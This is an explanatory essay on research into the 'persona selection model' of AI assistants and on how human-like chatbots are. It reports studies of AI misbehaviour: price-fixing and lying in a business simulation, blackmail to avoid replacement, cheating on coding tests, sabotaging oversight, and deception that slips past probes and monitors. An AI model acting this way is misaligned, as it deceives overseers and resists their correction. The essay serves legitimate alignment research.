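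Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a list of instructions for making anthrax, outside a conversation format. A model that only predicted documents would continue the list, but Claude always changed the subject. The refusal therefore does not depend on the text being presented as the Assistant's turn.

Traits can also pass from other characters to the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, particularly if it resembled them. The simple update doesn't explain this, because a story about somebody else gives no direct evidence about the Assistant's persona. A likely explanation is that the characters and the Assistant share parameters. If the Assistant draws on the model's general idea of a helpful professional, a story that changes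 that idea will also change the Assistant.

Post-training also adds some features and skills that the base model lacked. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. In several studies, such features related to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the markers that separate speakers. A small share of features could still greatly affect behaviour, since refusing a request changes the whole reply. Training can also teach new skills. In one study the essay cites, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, but in another, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data.

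### What might stand behind the character

In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profits, it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Something in the system was choosing actions for their results. Marks and colleagues compare several possible explanations, including that it was always the Assistant and that the network might have aims that belong to no character.

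On the operating-system view, the network runs the Assistant character much as a computer runs a program, and any goals belong to the character alone. Post-training may add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that blocks certain content, but these don't plan or have goals.

On the router view, post-training also creates a mechanism that chooses which persona will speak. If developers rewarded a chatbot for keeping users talking, for example, the network might learn to change persona whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then pursue the user's attention, even if no persona wanted it.

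A router could deceive people without any character telling a lie. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob, who doesn't know. The user would read the same denial in both cases. A probe that had learned to recognise lying characters might detect the first case but miss the second.

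The third picture is the "shoggoth", named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In this picture, the network itself is an agent whose aims may be nothing like a person's, and it plays the Assistant only while that serves those aims. On this view, unlike the others, we could not predict what the system might do in an unusual situation even if we knew the Assistant's character completely.

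There are also intermediate possibilities. Another human-like character might be playing the Assistant, or the network might be following a story in which the Assistant eventually goes wrong. In the second case, the network might write a helpful assistant who slowly becomes corrupt, like a character in a television drama, even though the Assistant never planned to.

Each of these pictures could explain the coin-flip result. A shoggoth might share the Assistant's preferences, an operating system might let the Assistant's traits carry over into other voices, and a storyteller might have learned that events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Other evidence counts against the strong version of the shoggoth picture. Outside a chat format, post-trained models mostly continue documents as base models do, as with the cat poem, and show no sign of pursuing a consistent goal.

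Marks and colleagues also argue that reusing personas is the easiest way to fit the training data. Pre-training has already taught the network to write as people with many different goals, and post-training mostly rewards behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers rather than starting again each time. The argument suggests that a separate agent is less likely but doesn't rule one out, and it depends on training continuing to reward behaviour that a persona might show.

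### How much of the character did anyone choose?

*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) argues that the base models behind the first assistants did not already know the persona that later training was meant to select, which made selecting it harder. Their training data included text about doctors, pirates and science-fiction robots, but nothing written by the kind of helpful AI chatbot their developers wanted, because none existed. A short list of virtues and some sample dialogues left most of the character open, and the models had to fill in the rest. As people wrote about chatbots and conversations with them spread online, that text entered the training data of later models, which learned from it what an AI assistant is like.

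*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the related worry that if the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers' personas, it may inherit values its developers never intended.

Gaps in the post-training examples matter because the update over characters can't separate two candidates that differ only in situations the examples leave out. Suppose one candidate is honest and the other behaves well only while it expects to be checked, but both would give the same answer to every question in post-training. Each example multiplies both probabilities by the same amount, so even after a million examples their ratio stays where pre-training set it. If the honest one was nine times as likely as the other before post-training, it will still be nine times as likely afterward.

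Marks and colleagues describe a case where fiction seems to have filled a gap left by post-training. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a well-known thought experiment about badly chosen goals, and post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded a wish to make them. But the opening words called for a secret goal, so the completion shows where the model's ideas about AI come from, not that the model has this goal.

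People disagree about how much writing about possible future alignment problems affects models. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with almost all of nostalgebraist's essay *the void* but doubted that such writing has a substantial effect. A commenter on the essay accepted that post-training pushes much harder against bad behaviour than pre-training text pushes towards it. But the commenter argued that many characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout training, and that the pre-training text may affect which of them the model ends up with.

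An experiment that Marks and colleagues cite supports the commenter. When researchers added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's pre-training data, the resulting assistant behaved worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Marks and colleagues therefore favour adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training data. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long description of the character the company wants Claude to have, partly as an attempt to supply a persona that fiction doesn't contain, such as one comfortable with being switched off.

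A better-described character isn't necessarily more consistent. In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote that the personas of AI assistants seem increasingly incoherent, but called these subjective observations. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters, and found that their scores were persistently unstable across more than two million responses. That doesn't show a decline over time, and the instability may partly reflect the use of questionnaires designed for people. The persona selection model is compatible with some inconsistency, because post-training may leave several versions of the Assistant probable, with different ones appearing depending on the conversation. But the more often that happens, the less useful it is to know "the" Assistant's character.

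### Does heavy reinforcement learning weaken the personas?

Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did when janus and Andreas described base models as simulators. This could matter because reinforcement learning doesn't need a persona. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program, learned only by playing against itself, so any goals it pursues can't have come from characters in text. A language model trained long enough on rewards might likewise develop ways of pursuing goals that didn't come from any writer.

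The experiments above involved fairly short training. Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers seems to have drawn on existing characters, since the model named some of them in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues also trained models to cheat on real programming problems, such as by satisfying the tests without solving the task. These models gave no malicious answers on the main set of questions, but they became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage human oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active in one of them. An existing persona may therefore explain part of this change too, though the bad behaviour was much closer to the cheating that the researchers had rewarded.

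Marks and colleagues expect that more post-training will give other kinds of goal-seeking more opportunity to develop. The risk would be greatest in tasks for which no human character is a useful model, such as running hundreds of factories at once from raw sensor readings. It seems to them that the persona selection model predicted behaviour no worse at the end of 2025 than at the start, although reinforcement learning grew substantially that year. This is an informal judgement by people who favour the account, and it does not cover the current models.

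Some of their critics think training might gradually distort the Assistant instead of replacing it. Training could stretch what counts as honest when honesty gets in the way of a task, or turn useful habits, such as gathering resources, into goals in their own right. This change would fit neither picture well. The result would still derive from a persona, but it might no longer resemble anyone in the training data.

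Researchers could look for this by applying the methods above to copies of a model saved throughout a long run of reinforcement learning. If personas continue to govern behaviour, vectors computed from the base model should steer the last copy about as well as the first and still predict how it behaves on unfamiliar tasks. If the vectors gradually lose their effect while the model gets better at pursuing goals, something other than the original personas must increasingly govern its behaviour.

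## In which respects does the finished system resemble a human?

A chatbot could talk like a person and still make mistakes that no person would make, or get a sum right by a method nobody uses. Its behaviour, errors, values, internal workings and motives therefore need separate tests, and human likeness in one is only weak evidence of likeness in the others. The result may also depend on whether the chatbot is compared with one person or with a population, because a model that learned from many writers might match the population without resembling any one person in it.

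### Talking like a person

Marks and colleagues give examples of chatbots describing themselves as human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained how "our ancestors" came to seek it out. That phrase is so common in articles about diet that it may not mean much, but stock wording is a less plausible explanation for some of the other examples. OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have miscopied a number from the screen. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

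Chatbots also express emotions without being asked to. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing a Pokémon game, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language, and panic is unlikely to help Gemini win. They think the network models the Assistant on people and predicts what a person in the Assistant's position would express. They also expect chatbots to copy the emotional expressions of earlier chatbots, which may be a more direct source of some of this language.

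The model's message about a blazer shows how little such talk establishes, since a human shopkeeper might well have written the same message, but the model had no blazer.

### Choosing like a person

Psychology experiments allow a stricter comparison, because they record what people chose as well as what they said. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on transcripts of 160 experiments. The transcripts contain over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly pick one of two slot machines and see how many points they win. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They computed the loss only on the tokens that recorded a person's choice.

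They then tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, which means it typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person actually made. The loss was 0.58 (56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 (57%) for models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead when the story behind a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a task with two options gained a third.

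Critics doubt that this makes Centaur behave like a person. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can predict a person's next choice well and yet behave differently from that person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose someone picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right-hand one 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a program that made its own choices by this rule would never switch.

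When Centaur played such a game by itself, it adapted only weakly after the payouts reversed, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama without the extra training adapted more convincingly, even though it was worse at prediction. The researchers compared Centaur's play in this game with that of a simple learning model rather than real participants, but Centaur also differed from people in two other tasks. In one, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. In the other, a card-sorting test outside its training, it made many more errors than people do.

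In the exploration task, which Binz and colleagues had also run, Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54 on average, compared with 53) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Both results could be right, because a player can explore about the right amount overall without adjusting to the number of choices left.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four. When the researchers removed everything except the choices, it still did better on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, which might include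 people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

Centaur did significantly worse in these conditions than with the original text, so it does make some use of the instructions. The misleading instruction is also a weaker test than it seems, because the transcript still shows a participant who often presses other keys. A good predictor would infer that this person is ignoring the instruction and keep predicting a mixture of keys.

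Other critics object that Centaur can do things people can't. Science (2025) reported complaints that it recalls too many digits and produces reaction times faster than any human's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a model of behaviour without cognition, since the same method could fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced it. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur was much better at predicting people in a set of economic games (64% correct) than at predicting an artificial agent with matched statistics (35%). Human participants had shown the same pattern. But this tested what Centaur learned from human data, and the same method might have learned the agent's behaviour if the researchers had trained it on that.

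*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects more generally that Centaur's supporters seem to assume, without defending the assumption, that matching human outputs is enough. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, though he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for such theories.

Chatbots also differ from people in how much their answers vary when a problem has several correct ones. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave people and three chatbots simple puzzles with three to eight correct answers each, such as finding any legal placement in a sudoku. They scored the variety of the correct answers from 0, if every attempt gave the same one, to 1, if all were equally common. People averaged 0.82, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.48, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 and GPT-5.6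 Sol 0.29. On sudoku, GPT scored 0.02, giving the same answer almost every time. The chatbots' choices were more like one another's than like people's, and giving the chatbots a human persona didn't consistently help.

In this study each person solved a puzzle once, while each chatbot solved it a hundred times. A person who solved the same puzzle a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts might be repetitive too, so the low scores don't show that a chatbot differs from an individual. But a program that faithfully reproduced many people's choices would vary as much as the crowd does, and these chatbots varied less. They had all been through post-training, so we can't tell from this result how varied their base models were.

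Two superficial changes to a puzzle, highlighting some of its squares and showing it in mirror image, also changed the chatbots' choices more than people's. People's choices depended more on the puzzle they had just solved.

### Mistakes that people make, and mistakes that they don't

Language models make some of the same reasoning errors that psychologists have found in people. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that models, like people, judge an argument's logic partly by whether its conclusion is believable.

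Newer models may be losing some human biases. People sometimes rate "rain and wind tomorrow" as more likely than "rain tomorrow", which can't be right, because every day with both has rain. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026), Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills looked for this and related errors in GPT-5's probability judgements and compared them with a large set of human ones. GPT-5's judgements were more coherent than people's, so its better reasoning made it less human-like.

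Another kind of error seems to come from the training task. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, predicted that language models would do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. One such task is decoding a message in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, since the rule allows only one answer. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

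Bayes' rule suggests why. The probability of an answer, given the coded message, is proportional to

p(answer) × p(coded message | answer).

If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the second factor would be zero for every wrong answer, so the first factor would have no effect. Suppose instead that its decoding is unreliable and favours the right word over a more familiar one by only 10 to 1. If the familiar word is 100 times as common in that position, the model will favour the familiar word by 10 to 1. A person reading bad handwriting makes the same kind of mistake, but few people would make it with a cipher they could work through letter by letter.

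Training models to reason reduced this effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It was almost as accurate on rare versions of tasks as on common ones, until the researchers made the tasks harder. Even when it was equally accurate on both versions, it sometimes used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first.

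In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) found that newer models were still biased toward familiar text. They removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one of the originals, a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves on Friday after a three-day visit, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

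Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly, compared with 50.5% of the originals. The better the models had memorised a riddle, the more often they failed on its altered version.

This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. The models answered without extended reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether today's best systems still fail when they reason first. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, and those people might be the most likely to make the models' mistake. People do make similar mistakes, and many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though the ark was Noah's.

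A question about a car wash became a popular test for chatbots in 2026. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples in which Gemini and DeepSeek recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) examined this error in seven models with downloadable parameters. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of them preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. The researchers then varied the distance and found that the need to bring the car raised the log-odds of driving by roughly the same amount at every distance. Someone who had noticed that the car must be at the car wash would say "drive" at any distance, but these six models switched from walking to driving only as the distance grew, at a point between 200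 metres and 3 kilometres that depended on the model.

However, some people fail this test too. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, also put the question to 10,000 people, and reportedly only 71.5% chose to drive. A single wrong answer therefore doesn't distinguish a model from a person, but how the answers change with distance might.

People and chatbots are also partly alike in what they find difficult. In the study of puzzles with several right answers, Wang and colleagues compared how long people took with how many reasoning tokens the chatbots used. Within a puzzle type, the puzzles that took people longer also tended to take the chatbots more tokens, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. The hardest types differed, however. Arithmetic took people the longest but the chatbots the fewest tokens, while mazes took the chatbots the most tokens but were quicker than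 average for people.

Marks and colleagues accept that some errors are not human-like, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They attribute these errors to the network's limited ability, not to the character it is portraying. Similarly, a character in a story may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know the right temperature. This reasonably explains many odd mistakes, but it makes the persona selection model harder to test, because we often can't tell from the mistakes alone whether the network is portraying an alien character or portraying a human one badly.

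### Stable values, and whose values they are

If a system has values, its choices should be consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave models many choices between pairs of outcomes and tested how well a single scale of value could explain what they chose. Larger models chose more consistently. Some of the resulting values were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's tendency to value lives in some countries more than lives in others.

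Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They offered it every pairing of 64 activities, in both orders, and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. These preferences were strong, since a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 in favor of choosing the higher-scoring activity.

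Other experiments make models' values look less stable. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) found that models' answers to a political questionnaire changed with the wording, with how firmly the prompt made them choose an option, and when they could answer in their own words. Marks and colleagues describe a contradiction within a single reply. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was true. The researchers suggest that the network portrays the Assistant both as a character who says "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and as one who knows the answer.

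The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can choose consistently among questions in one format and still choose differently when the format changes. Someone who strongly opposes fraud will oppose it however a pollster asks, and a similar test would show which of a model's preferences deserve to be called values. Perfect consistency wouldn't make a model more like a person, though, since people's preferences are often contradictory too. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* argues that the contradictions follow different patterns in people and models, and probably have different causes, so it isn't enough to say that both are inconsistent.

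Human values also vary from place to place. *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were most like those from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Their similarity to a country's answers fell as that country's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of −0.70.

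*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar pattern in five OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o. The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompting the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country moved their answers closer to local ones for 71–81% of countries and territories, so these models could produce a wider range of values than they showed by default. The default could come from the mix of web text, post-training or both. Models have also changed a great deal since these studies.

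The other comparisons also drew on particular groups of people. Everyone who solved the puzzles that had several answers was in the United States, and the people who answered the riddles came from Princeton University's pool of research participants. A model could differ from these groups without differing from people in general.

### What happens inside

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for what underlies Claude's emotional language. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then computed an "emotion vector" for each word from the model's internal state, much as other researchers had computed persona vectors.

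The vectors responded to the meaning of a message and not just to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the researchers varied only the size of the dose. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

Changing the vectors also changed Claude's choices. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector as Claude read about an activity, the activity's Elo score rose by 212 points on average, enough to raise a 50% chance of Claude choosing it to 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce a 50% chance to 15%.

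Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same research, describes how emotion vectors affect more serious behaviour. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time in a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. A moderate increase in "angry" also led to more blackmail. With a large increase, the model told the whole company about the affair, as a furious person might, and so lost its leverage over the executive.

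The "desperate" vector also increased cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In some cases the model cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so these representations can be active even when the text contains no emotional language.

The vectors also differ clearly from human emotions. They mainly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, which may be the Assistant's, a story character's or an email sender's. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood in the network's activity, though the network can draw on emotional passages earlier in the text. They stress that the vectors don't show that the model feels anything. The vectors come from stories that Claude was asked to write, so they may represent how people write about emotions better than how emotions work.

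Arithmetic is a clearer example of an unfamiliar method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, another calculated that its last digit was 5, and combining the two gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

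People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, but the model's mistake probably has a cause specific to how it learned. It learned to explain addition from people's explanations and to do addition by whatever method lowered the loss, and nothing in pre-training required its explanation to match its method.

### Human or alien motives

Motives matter most in untested situations, where we can't rely on past behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs trained by methods like today's will end up with alien preferences that are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). They argue partly by analogy with evolution. Nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and in their view it is just as hard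 to predict from an AI's training what it will want.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a list of bad behaviour by chatbots. The list includes Claude's blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks, ChatGPT's flattery of its users, and the antisemitic posts in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues, who run the AI company Mechanize, reply that people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was a person, so everything on the list is human behaviour.

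They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everyone considers lending money at interest wrong will very probably think so too.

Barnett and colleagues are right that the list is poor evidence of alien motives. In the blackmail experiments, a representation of desperation learned from human writing helped cause the blackmail. But a system with alien aims could also have learned to blackmail and flatter from human text, so human-looking misconduct doesn't establish human motives either.

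The same problem affects good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its aims, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. We trust the coworker partly because we know from long experience that people rarely poison one another, and we have no such experience with AIs much more powerful than today's.

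Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any human-like motives models learn from human text will survive heavy reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works. *Anthropomorphic vs Biological reasoning for thinking about human analogies for LLM behavior* (2026) suggests that reward could also make models resemble us. It distinguishes traits that models copy from human text, such as personas, from traits that reward or evolution may produce in any organism, and places emotions in the second group. Traits in that group should also appear in animals, and more reinforcement learning might strengthen them.

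The research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives little support to this view of emotions. Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors came from pre-training and that post-training changed how active they were, making "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, for example, and "enthusiastic" less active.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with alien motives can still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. On this view, we should spend less effort judging how strange a system's motives are and more finding out whether they would lead it to break the rules when the stakes are high.

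Marks and colleagues consider the human likeness useful in practice. They recommend reasoning about the Assistant in human terms, but not about the network that produces it. For example, developers who want the Assistant to keep its instructions secret could train it to say that it has none, or that it can't reveal them. The first answer is a lie, and training on it may make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Similarly, training the Assistant to deny that it has emotions might teach the network to portray someone who has them and hides them.

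Marks and colleagues say what would count as evidence against their view. The other entries in the table are inferences from what each position claims.

| Position | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: AIs will have alien preferences | AIs with much more power, and real chances to misuse it, continue to act on recognisably human values in unfamiliar situations |
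| Byrnes: human-like motives won't survive heavy reinforcement learning | Models with far more of this training still act from loyalty or guilt when it costs them reward |
| Barnett and colleagues: observed conduct is good evidence of motives | A model with a long record of ordinary conduct turns out to have been pursuing an aim that no person has |
| Carlsmith: safe motives need not be human-like | Models that follow instructions reliably in tests break them in realistic new situations because of strange motives |
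| Marks and colleagues: the Assistant has human-like traits | Assistants behave very differently from any real person or fictional character, in ways that limited ability doesn't explain |

The first of these observations is the hardest to make safely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp divide between AIs too weak to resist correction and AIs that nobody can correct, so the decisive test would come too late to act on. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to gain power gradually, with a long period when they can resist control only in some circumstances. During that period, developers could watch whether AIs behave less like humans as their opportunities to resist grow. But this monitoring would not detect a system that behaves well until it is confident of getting its way.
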